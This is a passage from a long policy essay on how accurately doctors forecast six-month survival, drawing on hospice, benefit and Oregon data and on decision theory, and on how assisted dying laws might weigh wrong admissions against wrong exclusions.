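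Lord Markham thought peers broadly agreed that AI could inform the decision but that a human must make it. Lord Falconer, the bill's sponsor in the Lords, fully agreed but saw no need to write this into the bill. He said doctors and panel members who failed in their duties could go to prison for up to five years, which could not happen to a machine.

Falconer's answer settles who is responsible, but not how much weight a doctor may give a score. A doctor who signs a certificate because the software showed 70% has legally made the decision, even if she cannot explain or check the forecast. One peer asked how the law would stop a "time-poor doctor" from using AI as a shortcut. Parliament could have required doctors to record any model they consulted and the figure it gave, which would at least have let a reviewer see whether they simply followed it.

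Coffey withdrew the amendment without a vote. She did not rule out raising AI again at the report stage, when the Lords would next have considered changes to the bill, but the bill ran out of time before then.

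## What happens where limits are in force

Doctors have certified patients under prognosis limits for decades, so there are now millions of forecasts to check. Hospice and benefit records provide the clearest evidence of how accurate those forecasts were. The figures published by assisted dying programmes provide much less.

### Hospice care in the United States

More than half of the Medicare patients who died in 2024 had used hospice care, according to *Hospice services* (2026), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments. Their median stay was 19 days, and a quarter stayed five days or fewer. The mean was 99.6 days, because one in ten stayed 291 days or longer.

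CMS's *Hospice Monitoring Report* (2026) shows that 17.6% of the people who died in hospice or left it in the year to September 2025 had spent more than 180 days there over their lifetimes. All of them had outlived the six-month prognosis in their first certificate. Others left sooner and lived past six months elsewhere, so the first prognosis was right for at most 82% of patients.

In the Australian and Korean studies, 63% to 70% of the patients whom oncologists expected to die within six months did so. Hospice doctors may appear more accurate mainly because their patients enter hospice so late. More than half of the people in the CMS figures spent 30 days or fewer in hospice, and a doctor who waits until a patient has weeks to live will seldom be wrong in predicting death within six months.

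Each new period of hospice care requires a fresh certificate that the patient will probably die within six months. Anyone who has been in hospice continuously for more than a year has had at least six of these forecasts, and at least three have already proved wrong. In 2024 Medicare spent $28.3 billion on hospice care, including $6.6 billion for days after a patient's first year. Patients with stays of more than 180 days accounted for just over 60% of all spending.

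Hospices rarely seem to use renewal to withdraw a patient's terminal prognosis. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the number of people who left hospice after more than 180 days of care rose by a third, from 193,820 to 257,438. The number discharged as no longer terminally ill barely changed, from 87,110 to 88,851.

Hospices discharged 19.1% of departing patients alive in 2025. That is not an error rate, since only 31% of those patients (about 6% of all departures) left because the hospice no longer thought them terminally ill. Another 36% gave up the benefit by choice, and most of the rest moved away or changed hospices.

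Some of the long stays reflect the way Medicare pays. A hospice receives a daily rate whether or not anyone visits, and its staff visit most at the beginning and end of a stay, so a long period in between is profitable. Patients of for-profit hospices who died in 2024 had stayed 120 days on average, compared with 71 days at non-profit ones. For-profit hospices take more patients with slow illnesses, but they also keep patients with the same type of illness longer, averaging 194 days for neurological conditions compared with 129 at non-profits.

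That gap may have a benign explanation, since for-profit hospices may simply admit people earlier, and MedPAC notes that a stay of under a week is generally thought to help patients and families less. What hospices do near Medicare's payment cap is harder to explain benignly. A hospice must repay anything it receives above a set amount multiplied by its number of patients. In 2026, that amount is equivalent to about 178 days of home care per patient. Coe and Rosenkranz, whom MedPAC cites, found that hospices close to the cap admitted 5.8% more patients in the last quarter of the accounting year and discharged 4.3% more alive. Admitting patients raises a hospice's allowance and discharging them reduces its bills, but neither incentive is related to how long a patient will live.

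In 2023 about 28% of hospices exceeded the cap, though they cared for only 8% of patients. Outside Arizona, California, Nevada and Texas, about 6% of hospices exceeded it. MedPAC thinks the long stays and frequent live discharges at hospices over the cap suggest that they admit people who do not meet the six-month limit.

In April 2026, CMS proposed scoring hospices on measures such as the share of patients who stay 180 days or longer (CMS, 2026). *CMS Posts FY 2027 Hospice Wage Index Final Rule*, a summary by the hospice accreditor CHAP, lists that share and the share of live discharges among the nine measures in the final version. CMS said the pattern of results could indicate that some patients were not eligible.

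A hospice could also get a high score by applying the limit as written. Under a 50% test, about 24% of approved patients would live past six months if their median survival times were spread evenly up to that limit. The national figure of at least 17.6% is therefore not evidence of abuse by itself. A hospice can lower its score by admitting people later, which would make the shortest stays more common.

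### What makes a forecast false in court

Paying hospices by the day and basing eligibility on opinion invite fraud. The Congressional Research Service lists the role of professional judgment in prognosis among the reasons hospice care may be vulnerable. But prosecutors then have to show that an opinion was false, and *United States v. AseraCare* (2019) made that difficult.

The government accused AseraCare, a hospice chain, of billing Medicare for patients who were not terminally ill. It drew a sample of 223 from about 2,180 patients who had received at least a year of continuous care. A palliative care doctor working for the government read their records and judged 123 ineligible for at least part of their stay. AseraCare's experts disagreed. The jury sided with the government on 104 patients, but the trial judge concluded that she had instructed the jury wrongly, ordered a new trial and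 then gave judgment for AseraCare without holding one.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with her about the law and held that a reasonable disagreement between doctors does not make a certificate false. The government would have to show something more, for example that the certifying doctor had not looked at the records, did not believe the forecast, or had reached a view that no reasonable doctor could hold. The court sent the case back so that the government could try to show this, and the two sides settled in 2020 for $1 million. That year the Third Circuit disagreed in a case about another hospice company, Care Alternatives, holding that a jury may decide between conflicting medical opinions.

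Every patient in the AseraCare sample had outlived the forecast in the first certificate by months, but that did not settle whether the certificate was false. The court's approach suits a forecast, since a well-founded forecast can still turn out wrong. It also means that the law does little about a doctor who is honest and careful but habitually too pessimistic. A reviewer looking at an assisted death would have to apply much the same test to the notes, but without knowing how long the patient would have lived.

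### The Dutch care package

The Netherlands offered terminal care based on a three-month survival forecast. Unlike in the United States, patients did not have to give up treatment, and once they qualified they stayed eligible until death, with no renewals. Jansen and colleagues found much the same pattern of survival and spending as in the United States.

| | US hospice care | Dutch care package, 2009–2014 |
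|---|---|---|
| Limit | 6 months, renewable | 3 months, no renewal |
| Median | 19 days | 15 days |
| Three quarters within | 90 days | 42 days |
| Nine tenths within | 291 days | 112 days |
| Outlived the limit | At least 17.6% (2025) | 12.4% |
| Share of spending on long-stay patients | Just over 60% (stays over 180 days) | 59% (care for more than 90 days) |

The American figures are days in hospice for people who died in 2024, and the Dutch figures are survival from the day the package began. According to MedPAC, patients enter hospice late because doctors put off discussing it, patients want to try every treatment first, and the benefit makes them give up treatment aimed at the terminal illness. Dutch patients came just as late without that last rule, which suggests it is not the main cause.

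Over time, Dutch doctors also signed later in their patients' illnesses. Median survival after the package began fell from 18 days for people who qualified in 2009 to 13 days for those who qualified in 2014. Across the whole period, it was 17 days for people with cancer and nine for people with other physical illnesses. Doctors are less sure of their forecasts for heart or lung disease, and many may have waited for the final crisis before signing.

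About 11% of the patients received care for more than 90 days, and they accounted for 59% of the spending. Over the six years, their care cost roughly €60,000 per patient, compared with about €5,000 for the others. Paying by the day always concentrates spending on the patients who live longest. Even if all the patients had faced the same constant risk of death, the 11% who stayed longest would have used about 35% of the days. The remaining difference suggests that doctors certified a small group whose outlook was quite different from that of the other patients, including one who lived for another 2,006 days.

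Medicare required a new forecast every few months for that group, while the Dutch system required none. In both, a small minority of patients accounted for about three fifths of the spending. Renewing forecasts may still have removed some patients who improved, but it did not prevent this concentration of spending.

### The claim that one in five were alive after three years

British opponents of assisted dying often cite a statistic about welfare benefits. Gillies, in *Assisted dying's problems are unsolvable*, writes that one in five people "given six months to live by an NHS doctor" are alive three years later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) released the figures to The Telegraph under freedom of information law, and Right To Life UK's *Assisted suicide row as 1 in 5 given six months to live* reproduces them.

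| Year of award | People awarded the benefit | Alive three years later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 360 | 70 | 19% |
| 2018 | 1,980 | 420 | 21% |
| 2019 | 4,020 | 820 | 20% |
| 2020 | 5,430 | 960 | 18% |
| Total | 11,790 | 2,270 | 19% |

The one-in-five figure is calculated correctly, but it covers a narrower group than the claim does. Everyone counted was claiming Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit for people of working age on low incomes, and most terminally ill claimants use other benefits. DWP's *The Social Security (Special Rules for End of Life) Bill* (2022), an assessment of the change to a 12-month limit, counted 63,930 people in England and Wales across three disability benefits under the fast-track rules. More than half of them, 34,000, were on Attendance Allowance, which is for people over pension age. The figure leaves out these older patients, who make up most of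 the people who are dying.

Specialist nurses could also sign the certificates, so not all of them came from doctors. SPUC describes the claimants as people given less than a year to live, but those who qualified between 2017 and 2020 did so under the old six-month rule. The shorter limit makes the forecasts look worse, because at least 19% of the claimants lived six times that long. The number who outlived six months must be higher, but the figures do not include it.

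Another official figure seems to contradict the claim. Fast-track awards of Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit for working-age people, nearly always last three years. In April 2026 the minister Stephen Timms told Parliament, in *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), that only 30 people had reached the end of such an award and been reassessed in the previous 12 months. In a companion answer, Timms said there were about 15,000 new fixed-term awards a year. If awards had run at a similar rate three years earlier and one in five recipients had survived, about 3,000 people would have reached the end of their awards.

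The figure of 30 probably misses many survivors, because it counts only people who were reassessed. The size of the caseload supports this. In January 2022, 26,650 people were receiving PIP under the fast-track rules. The department's assessment implies roughly 25,000 new awards a year at that time, and the later answer suggests fewer. If new awards were steady, either number means the average award lasted more than a year, although the forecast was six months. A minority who lived for several years could produce that average even if most people died within six months.

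A substantial minority of claimants did outlive the limit by a long way, and the one-in-five figure is plausible for the younger claimants it describes. But it does not support Right To Life UK's expectation that as many as a fifth of people granted an assisted death would otherwise have lived far longer than six months. The fast track began in 1990 to get money to people who were dying before Attendance Allowance's six-month waiting period ended, and an unsure doctor could give a claimant the benefit of the doubt with little harm.

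DWP had little reason to object. Timms reported that 99% of fast-track PIP claims had succeeded over five years, excluding withdrawn claims, and explained the three-year awards by saying that prognosis "is not an exact science". When civil servants estimated the cost of moving to 12 months, the six-month rule had been in force for more than 30 years, but DWP held no data on the accuracy of prognoses, so they had to assume how much longer people would claim.

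### Doctors who will not certify

A doctor who expects a patient to die but is unsure when may refuse to sign. DWP's *Findings from the evaluation of the Special Rules for Terminal Illness process* (2021) reports complaints that the six-month rule made it hard for people with fluctuating illnesses to qualify, particularly those with motor neurone disease, and forced patients into conversations about life expectancy that they had not chosen to have. Of nearly 1,000 clinicians surveyed, 10% wanted to keep the six-month limit, 38% preferred 12 months and 34% preferred no time limit.

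BBC's *Hundred people die fighting for terminal illness benefits* describes a woman with Crohn's disease who had had 23 operations. Her doctor thought the illness would almost certainly kill her eventually but could not say that she had less than six months to live. She therefore had to claim PIP by the ordinary route, which gave her a ten-year award, when the fast track would have given her three years at most. In HuffPost's *Universal Credit*, a teacher with a very large tumour thought that many consultants avoid telling a 40-year-old mother of three that she has six months to live, a reluctance that has little to do with statistics.

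Even after a neurologist had certified that a patient with motor neurone disease had six months to live, a benefits assessor repeatedly asked the neurologist for more information, according to PoliticsHome's *DWP Questioned NHS Consultant Three Times Over Terminally Ill Patient's Condition*.

The charity Marie Curie, in *DWP failures mean dying people are rejected for vital support*, counted more than 2,000 people who died within six months of having a claim rejected, over the nearly two years after the government announced its review. These deaths are visible evidence of wrongful exclusion, but the count overstates the role of forecasting. Some people may have claimed by the ordinary route without asking a doctor for a certificate, and others may have died of something nobody foresaw.

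Many more eligible people never apply. King's College London's *One in three people are missing out on benefits* (2026) reports official data showing that 34% of people who died of a chronic illness had not claimed the disability benefits open to them under the fast-track rules. Better forecasting would help some of them, because doctors will not suggest a claim if they do not recognise that a patient is in the last year of life. Others may not have known that the benefits existed.

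### Oregon's figures

Oregon has published annual reports on assisted dying since its law took effect. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), doctors there wrote 637 prescriptions for lethal drugs in 2025, and 400 people died from taking them, including 42 whose prescriptions dated from earlier years.

| People who died from taking the drug | 1998–2023 | 2025 |
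|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,870 | 400 |
| Median time from first request to death | 39 days | 24 days |
| Lived more than six months after the prescription | 123 (4.3%) | 24 (6.0%) |
| Had cancer | 71% | 61% |
| Median length of relationship with the doctor | 9 weeks | 4 weeks |

The longest gap between a first request and a death in 2025 was 2,529 days, almost seven years. The share of patients who outlived six months was also about 6% in 2024, so the rise above the earlier rate is probably more than chance. The falling share of patients with cancer is a likely cause. Among hospice patients who died in 2024, the average stay was 51 days for cancer and 169 days for neurological disease.

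The share who never took the drug is less certain. Of the 637 people with new prescriptions, 358 had taken it by late January 2026 and 100 had died without taking it. Another 80 had died, but the state did not yet know whether they had taken it, and it knew nothing about the remaining 99. That year's share could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 44%. Of everyone prescribed the drug since 1998, 67% are known to have died from it.

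The US Conference of Catholic Bishops, which opposes assisted dying, notes that in 2019 Washington, whose law is modelled on Oregon's, stopped reporting the longest time between a first request and death, along with the length of the doctor-patient relationship. Without the longest times, readers cannot see even the most obvious forecasting errors.

### Why the drug hides a wrong forecast

Oregon's 6% is closer to a measure of how long people wait to take the drug, though supporters could read it as a very low error rate. If a patient takes the drug three weeks after asking for it, the record will look the same whether she had two months or five years to live. A forecast that she would die within six months can be shown wrong only if she is still alive after six months.

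Suppose doctors approve 100 people under a six-month limit. Sixty take the drug within the first month. Of the 40 who wait, 30 die of their illness within six months and ten are still alive. The doctors' error rate depends on how many of the 60 would have lived longer than six months without the drug.

| Assumption about the 60 who took the drug | Would have lived past six months | Error rate among all 100 |
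|---|---|---|
| None would have outlived the limit | 0 | 10% |
| They had the same outlook as those who waited | 15 | 25% |
| All would have outlived the limit | 60 | 70% |

The same records are consistent with every row. The middle row uses the usual assumption in survival studies, that people who drop out have the same survival chances as those who remain. That assumption is unsafe here because people who feel stronger than expected have a reason to wait. Those who wait are therefore likely to live longer, and the middle row probably overstates the error. But how many of the people who acted early had years left cannot be determined from the records.

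Forecasts also look more accurate when patients take the drug sooner. If everyone took it on the day of the prescription, nobody would outlive six months and the visible error rate would be zero, regardless of the doctors' skill. Oregon's median time from request to death has fallen by more than a third, partly because patients close to death have been able to skip the waiting period since 2020. Victoria's shorter process from 2027 may have a similar effect on its figures.

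A post-mortem examination could confirm the diagnosis and show how far the disease had spread, but not how the patient would have responded to the next treatment. The best remaining evidence comes from people who had the same kind of certificate but no lethal drug. Hospice figures are the natural comparison because 92% of Oregon's patients had enrolled in hospice care. If at least 17.6% of the 400 people who died in 2025 would have outlived the limit, that is about 70 people or more. At the 30% rate found among Australian oncologists' patients, it would be 120.

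Both numbers may be too high. Doctors expected 30% of the people with new prescriptions in 2025 to die within 15 days of their first request, and people that close to death are rarely admitted by mistake. The hospice population also includes many people with dementia, few of whom could qualify for the drug. But the true figure is unlikely to be as low as the 24 people the state could count.

Oregon could narrow the uncertainty without changing its law. Survival forecasts can be fully checked only for people who die without taking the drug, and the state could publish how long each of them lived after the prescription. They are not a random sample of those approved, so the figures would not give an error rate for the whole programme, but they would show whether doctors were badly wrong about this group.

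### People who never reach a prescription

Oregon's records begin when a doctor writes a prescription, so they omit patients who were refused because a doctor expected them to live nine months, and patients who died between their first and second requests. The bodies that oversee assisted dying in Victoria and New Zealand do count applicants who die before completing the process. The limit is not necessarily to blame for such a death, since a patient may have asked late for her own reasons, but a limit that makes people wait until they are near death makes such deaths more likely.

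If patients receiving the Dutch care package had first asked for an assisted death on the day they qualified for the care, half of them would have died before Oregon's ordinary 15-day wait ended. People who want an assisted death probably ask earlier than this, but many still do not ask early enough. Oregon exempts dying patients from the wait, and in 2025 the exemption applied to 193 of the 637 people who received prescriptions.

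Doctors' refusals are easier to check than their approvals. A patient refused because doctors expect her to live past the limit does not receive the drug. Unless she reapplies and qualifies, she will die of her illness, and the date of her death can be recorded. If she dies four months later, the refusal was a mistake. A programme that followed every refused applicant could learn how many dying people its limit had excluded, but it could never learn how many people it had approved by mistake.

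## How forecast error should count when a decision cannot be undone

Legislators who set a prognosis limit have to decide how bad it is to admit someone who would have outlived the limit, compared with refusing someone who is dying. Medical decision theory has a rule for converting that judgment into a minimum probability of death for eligibility. The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about what harm a wrong forecast does to someone who asked to die.

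### The threshold rule

In 1975 the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a rule for when to treat patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Suppose a woman may have a blood clot. A blood-thinning drug will help her if she has one, but may make her bleed for no benefit if she doesn't. Her doctor should give the drug if a clot is likely enough for the expected benefit to outweigh the expected harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this minimum probability as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't.

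The same reasoning works for a prognosis limit. Let *p* be a patient's chance of dying within the horizon, *A* the harm of wrongly admitting someone and *E* the harm of wrongly excluding someone. If the doctor admits the patient, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *A*, because admission is a mistake only if the patient would have outlived the horizon. If the doctor refuses, the expected harm is *p* × *E*. Admitting does less expected harm when

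*p* > *A* / (*A* + *E*)

This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with *E* in place of *B* and *A* in place of *H*. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. It is 50% if they are equal, 80% if a wrong admission is four times as bad as a wrong exclusion, and 90% if it is nine times as bad. A law that requires death to be expected on the balance of probabilities therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad, whether or not legislators discussed it. Baroness Lawlor's amendment, which set the threshold at 80%, treated a wrong admission as four times as bad.

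In the first section's example, doctors assessed 1,000 patients, wrongly admitted 105 and wrongly excluded 155. The table counts each wrong exclusion as one unit of harm and each wrong admission as one, four or nine. It also covers the more cautious doctors, who admitted only the 150 patients they felt surest about, and two policies that need no forecast.

| Who qualifies | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly excluded | Total harm if equal | Total harm at 4 to 1 | Total harm at 9 to 1 |
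|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| The cautious doctors' 150 | 15 | 265 | 280 | 325 | 400 |
| The first doctors' 350 | 105 | 155 | 260 | 575 | 1,100 |
| Everyone | 600 | 0 | 600 | 2,400 | 5,400 |

If wrongly admitting someone does as much harm as wrongly refusing someone, acting on the first doctors' answers does the least harm. If wrongly admitting someone does four times as much harm, acting on their answers is worse than admitting no one, because only 70% of the people they pick out die within six months and the break-even point is 80%. The cautious doctors' answers are better at that ratio. If wrongly admitting someone does nine times as much harm, acting on the cautious doctors' answers does as much harm as admitting no one.

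Of the patients the first doctors expected to die within six months, 70% did, as did 24% of those they expected to live longer. Their forecast is therefore worth using only if a wrong admission is between about 0.3 and 2.3 times as bad as a wrong exclusion. Those ratios correspond to admitting patients whose chance of dying within six months is at least 24% and 70%, respectively. Below that range, admitting everyone would do less harm than following the forecast, and above it, admitting no one would. The oncologists in the Australian and Korean studies were right about 70% and 63% of the patients they expected to die within six months. Admitting those patients would do less harm than admitting no one only if a wrong admission were less than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrong exclusion in the Australian case, or 1.7 times in the Korean one.

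These totals assume that everyone who qualifies takes the drug and that refused patients cannot reapply. In practice, perhaps a third of approved patients never take it, which lowers the average harm of a wrong admission. Some refused patients will live long enough to reapply, which lowers the harm of a wrong exclusion. Someone who opposes all assisted dying may not regard refusal as a harm. In that case *E* is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no forecast is good enough.

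Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease, so two patients with the same diagnosis can have different thresholds. A statute sets one threshold for everybody. Patients partly make up for this, because a woman who dreads losing time more than she dreads a hard death is unlikely to apply. Those who do apply probably mind a wrong admission less than the general public would, so a threshold based on the public's fears may be too high for them. But an applicant can weigh the two harms only if she knows roughly how likely each is, and she depends on the forecast for that.

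### The value of waiting

So far the doctor has had to decide today. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who can order a test before deciding whether to treat. This produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one and tests in between. When the forecast is about survival, the most useful test is often to see how the patient is doing in a month or two.

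Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) gave economists a way to value that kind of delay. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner could turn into farmland. She can never get the forest back once she clears it, but if she keeps it, she can still clear it later, when she may know whether it holds something valuable. Waiting has a value of its own when the choice is final, the outcome is uncertain and information will arrive in time to change the decision. If the uncertainty will never clear up, delay gains nothing and may do damage.

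*The option value of life* (Burri, 2021) applies this to ending one's own life. A patient learns that she has an incurable, progressive disease, with a 90% chance of years of pain and a 10% chance that her symptoms will stay mild. Burri values her whole life at 500 if she dies today, 400 if she lives on in pain and 600 if she lives on with mild symptoms. If she had to choose once and for all, living on would be worth 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 600, or 420 on average, so dying today would look better by 80 points.

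Now suppose she can wait until she knows which course the disease will take, and can still have an assisted death if it is the painful one. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 600, or 510, less whatever she suffers before she finds out. She should wait if that suffering amounts to less than ten points. It makes no difference how bad the painful future would be, because she can avoid it. The decision depends on how likely good news is, how good it would be and how much she loses by waiting for it. Burri calls this the good news principle.

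Severe pain while waiting could easily amount to a loss of more than ten points, and Burri accepts that dying at once can then be the rational choice. Better symptom control makes waiting easier to bear, which fits Chan and Lien's suggestion in *The value of planned death* (2010) that more spending on research into pain management could reduce demand for euthanasia.

The calculation also assumes that the patient can still choose later. In New Zealand she must be competent when she receives the drug. A hospital specialist in *Health care providers’ early experiences of assisted dying in Aotearoa New Zealand* recalled that people rushed to apply when the law was new, and some deteriorated until they could no longer consent. If the patient in Burri's example might lose capacity before she finds out how the disease will go, and so have to live through the painful future, waiting is better than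 dying today only if the chance of this is below one in nine. For someone with a brain tumour, the chance could well be higher.

Burri concludes that access to assisted dying makes it reasonable for many seriously ill people to go on living, since they know they can stop. The American judge Richard Posner made a similar argument in 1995 and thought legalisation might reduce suicide. VoxEU's *Assisted suicide laws increase suicide rates, especially among women* reports the opposite effect. This finding counts against Posner's prediction about total suicides, but some people may still postpone death while others go ahead because legalisation removes practical barriers and perhaps taboos. Gregory Ponthiere, an economist at Louvain, has answered Burri by treating life as a trust game between a person's successive selves. A woman who waits leaves the decision to a later self, whom she may not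 trust to decide as she would now.

A legislature could instead make everyone wait. The clinic described earlier shows the harm this would do. Half its patients have a median survival of two months and the other half 18 months, and the doctors cannot tell the two groups apart.

| Compulsory wait | Patients in 100 who die during it | Chance that a survivor dies within the next six months |
|---|---|---|
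| None | 0 | 54% |
| 1 month | 17 | 49% |
| 3 months | 38 | 40% |
| 6 months | 54 | 30% |

The wait produces information, since people with the longer outlook make up a growing share of the survivors. But about 15 of the 17 people who die in the first month are from the group with a two-month median, the people the law was meant to help. A wait that the patient chooses, knowing how she feels and what she fears, seems a much better way to get the same information.

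### What the harm is when the person asked

The harm of excluding a dying person who wants the drug is fairly clear, because she has to go through a death she hoped to avoid. This can happen without any forecast. *Barriers to connecting with the voluntary assisted dying system in Victoria, Australia* quotes a relative who told a man with heart failure that he wasn't eligible, because the family thought the law was only for cancer. Another participant said nobody had told a patient that death was likely within six months, and thought this was partly why the patient missed out.

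The harm of a wrong admission is harder to describe, because the person wanted to die and a doctor helped. At least three accounts of this harm lead to different laws.

One account measures the harm of a forecast error by how much life the person loses. In Burri's philosophical version, death is bad for someone if she would otherwise have had a better life. Less time lost then means a smaller harm, as Jansen, Wall and Miller (2019) say in *Drawing the line on physician-assisted death* when they compare a mistaken death in old age with one in youth. On this account the six-month mark matters little, because a woman who would have died on day 170 loses nearly as much as one who would have died on day 190, although only the second counts as wrongly admitted.

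The threshold rule also assumes that the harms stay the same whatever the probability is, as Djulbegovic and colleagues point out, and here they don't. If the risk of death is constant, a patient with a median survival of three months has a 75% chance of dying within six, and if she outlives that limit she will live about four more months on average. A patient with a median of two years has a 16% chance of dying within six months, and if he outlives the limit he will live nearly three more years on average. A single ratio of *A* to *E* will therefore be too strict for the first patient or too lenient for the second.

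Someone who cares about lost life should therefore want the law to base eligibility on a patient's chance of living a long time. It might admit only patients with at most a 5% chance of being alive in two years. If the risk of death is constant over time, that would cover patients with a median survival of up to about five and a half months, much the same people as a six-month limit with a 50% test. But it would exclude most of the London heart patients whose prognosis was "months", since a quarter of them lived at least 21 months. A lost month is a harm only if it would have been worth having, though, and the patient may think it would not.

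On another account, the wrong is that the patient decides on false information. Frost, Sinha and Gilbert (2014) summarise a debate between Oxford and Cambridge medical students in *Should assisted dying be legalised?* They describe a patient who asks for death because she expects to become dependent within weeks, when dependence is in fact many months away. With the right forecast, she would have chosen differently. They cite a study in which 17.3% of doctors' survival forecasts were too short, and ask whether it is acceptable for one patient in six to decide on a wrong prognosis.

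That figure overstates the problem, because it probably includes people who outlived a forecast of weeks by only a few weeks, and others whose reasons for asking had nothing to do with how long they were expected to live. Forecasts that are too long also affect these decisions, since a patient whose doctor is too hopeful may qualify too late, or put off asking until she has lost capacity. Frost and colleagues set these forecasts aside, though there were many more of them, because they thought they would not affect such decisions.

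If false information is the harm, the remedy is to describe the uncertainty honestly. Suppose a doctor expects a median survival of four months. By the Sydney researchers' rule of thumb, about half of such patients live two to eight months, and 5% to 10% live more than a year. A patient who knows this and takes the drug has not acted on a false belief, even if she would have been one of the long survivors. The law would then need a rule about what doctors must say, and might not need a time limit. Frost and colleagues suggest that nobody can give informed consent to death, because nobody knows what it is like. But that would also be a reason not to let patients refuse a ventilator, which the law allows.

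On the remaining account, the forecast error is not a wrong, because the ground for helping is suffering. Belgium admits people whose suffering is unbearable and cannot be relieved, however long they may live, as Sleeman and Chalmers note. Dutch law, quoted in *Interpreting and operationalizing the incurability requirement in Canada’s assisted dying legislation*, requires unbearable suffering "with no prospect of improvement". According to *Assisted death in eating disorders*, between 21% and 32% of people who have an assisted death in Switzerland each year do not have a fatal illness. If a wrong survival forecast does no harm, *A* is zero, so the threshold is zero and the time limit has no purpose.

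A doctor who certifies that suffering will not improve is also making a forecast, and a mistake can take decades from a patient's life. Jansen, Wall and Miller argue that doctors are less certain about treatment-resistant depression than about terminal illness. Clinicians have no agreed definition of treatment-resistant depression, and some patients with the label have been misdiagnosed or given too low a dose. Jansen, Wall and Miller would limit assisted dying to the terminally ill partly for that reason.

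Supporters of the suffering account often add that the person asked to die, so nobody wronged her. Germany's Constitutional Court came close to this view in February 2020, when it held that the right to a self-determined death does not depend on situations that other people define. *Beneficence‐Based Obligations and Ethics Consultation in Assisted Dying* uses the ruling to argue that conditions such as a six-month limit cannot rest on respect for autonomy, because they depend on an outsider's view of when dying is better than living, and a pluralistic society has no agreed standard for judging that.

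Jansen, Wall and Miller reply with the case of a 22-year-old with diabetes who wants to die after a romantic break-up. Almost every doctor would refuse her, so a competent request cannot be enough. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* adds that if the request alone justified the act, nobody could judge whether the patient's reasons were good or bad. These are strong arguments against a right to assistance for anyone who asks, but they give little reason to refuse a man who probably has nine months to live rather than five. Jansen, Wall and Miller concede that they adopt the exact time limit for convenience and because American laws already use it.

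They also argue that refusal harms patients less than supporters think, because a patient can legally stop eating and drinking in most of the places they consider. Doing so takes resolve and up to several weeks, which leaves time for a change of mind. Under the threshold rule, if this alternative halved the harm of wrong exclusion, a ratio of four to one would become eight to one, and the threshold would rise from 80% to 89%. But their argument concerns people with severe depression. The alternative probably did not halve the harm for the Frenchman who was choking more and more often, and whose family heard the same advice.

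A legislature does not have to choose one account, and the conditions it combines with the time limit change how much a wrong forecast matters. In New Zealand, everyone who qualifies must also be suffering unbearably and be in irreversible decline. Someone who would have outlived the six months still met those conditions. Under Oregon's law or the Westminster bill, eligibility depends almost entirely on closeness to death, and a person whose forecast was wrong may have had no other ground for qualifying. A law with a suffering condition can therefore accept a less certain forecast. New Zealand's practitioners might welcome that, since those interviewed in *Early experiences of the End of Life Choice Act 2019* unanimously called the six-month test the hardest criterion to apply.

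### Which errors each design reduces

The table compares ways of writing the law, using the 1,000 hypothetical patients. The original six-month test wrongly admitted 105 of them and wrongly excluded 155.

| Design | People with longer to live | People who are dying |
|---|---|---|
| A high stated probability | Fewer qualify: 15 if doctors admit only the 150 they are surest about | More miss out: 265 |
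| A 12-month limit | 50 more qualify who would live past six months | 55 fewer miss out in their last six months |
| A stage-of-illness test | More may qualify, such as people with stable advanced cancer | Fewer miss out, especially with heart or lung disease |
| A fully independent second doctor | Fewer qualify: 18 | More miss out: 250 |
| Repeated assessment | Doctors can catch errors in people who have not yet taken the drug | Refused patients can qualify later |
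| Approval well before supply | Doctors can check again before handing over the drug | Fewer die during the paperwork |
| Telling applicants the range of outcomes | The same number qualify, but some may decide to wait | Little change |

Requiring a high probability of death or a second independent doctor protects people with longer to live at the expense of people who are dying. A longer horizon does the reverse. Legislators choosing among these designs therefore need to decide how much worse it is to approve someone with longer to live than to refuse someone who is dying. If it is four times worse, two fully independent doctors produce a total harm of 322, compared with 575 for one doctor. If the harms are equal, two doctors do slightly worse than one, with a total of 268 compared with 260. Full independence is also hard to achieve, and Frost and colleagues warn that the first doctor's estimate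 may anchor the second's.

Repeated assessment and early approval can reduce both errors, because they add information. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds suggest a way to combine them. A doctor could refuse a patient whose chance of dying within six months is below, say, 25%, and approve and supply the drug above 75%. In between, doctors could settle the diagnosis, the patient's capacity and whether the request is voluntary while she is well enough to take part, then review the prognosis each month. New Zealand providers say some patients already come before they qualify, to get their "ducks lined up". Under this arrangement, these patients could finish most of the process early and would need only a short check if they declined suddenly.

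In Oregon and France, doctors don't have to reassess a patient's illness after approving an assisted death, even if the death takes place long afterward. The regular reviews that Sam Ahmedzai proposed would require them to.

Reviews could also push some people to act sooner. Suppose a woman approved under a six-month limit notices in the fourth month that she feels stronger. If approval lapses when the forecast turns out wrong, she has two months to use the drug before she loses access to it. Burri's reasoning implies that she should wait, because good news may be coming, but waiting helps only if she can still choose the drug later. A legislature could let approval stand for anyone who outlives the forecast, but the limit would then not apply to the very people for whom doctors have evidence that the forecast was wrong. The tradeoff is probably unavoidable, because letting approval stand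 protects people who might otherwise die early out of fear of losing the option but moves the law further from its stated purpose.

Telling applicants the range of outcomes takes little effort and changes none of the counts. It would help more if the doctor also asked whether the patient would still want the drug if she were one of the few who live for more than a year. If she says yes, her request does not depend on the forecast, and a forecast error matters less on the second and third accounts. If she says no, waiting is worth a good deal to her, and the doctor can tell her so.

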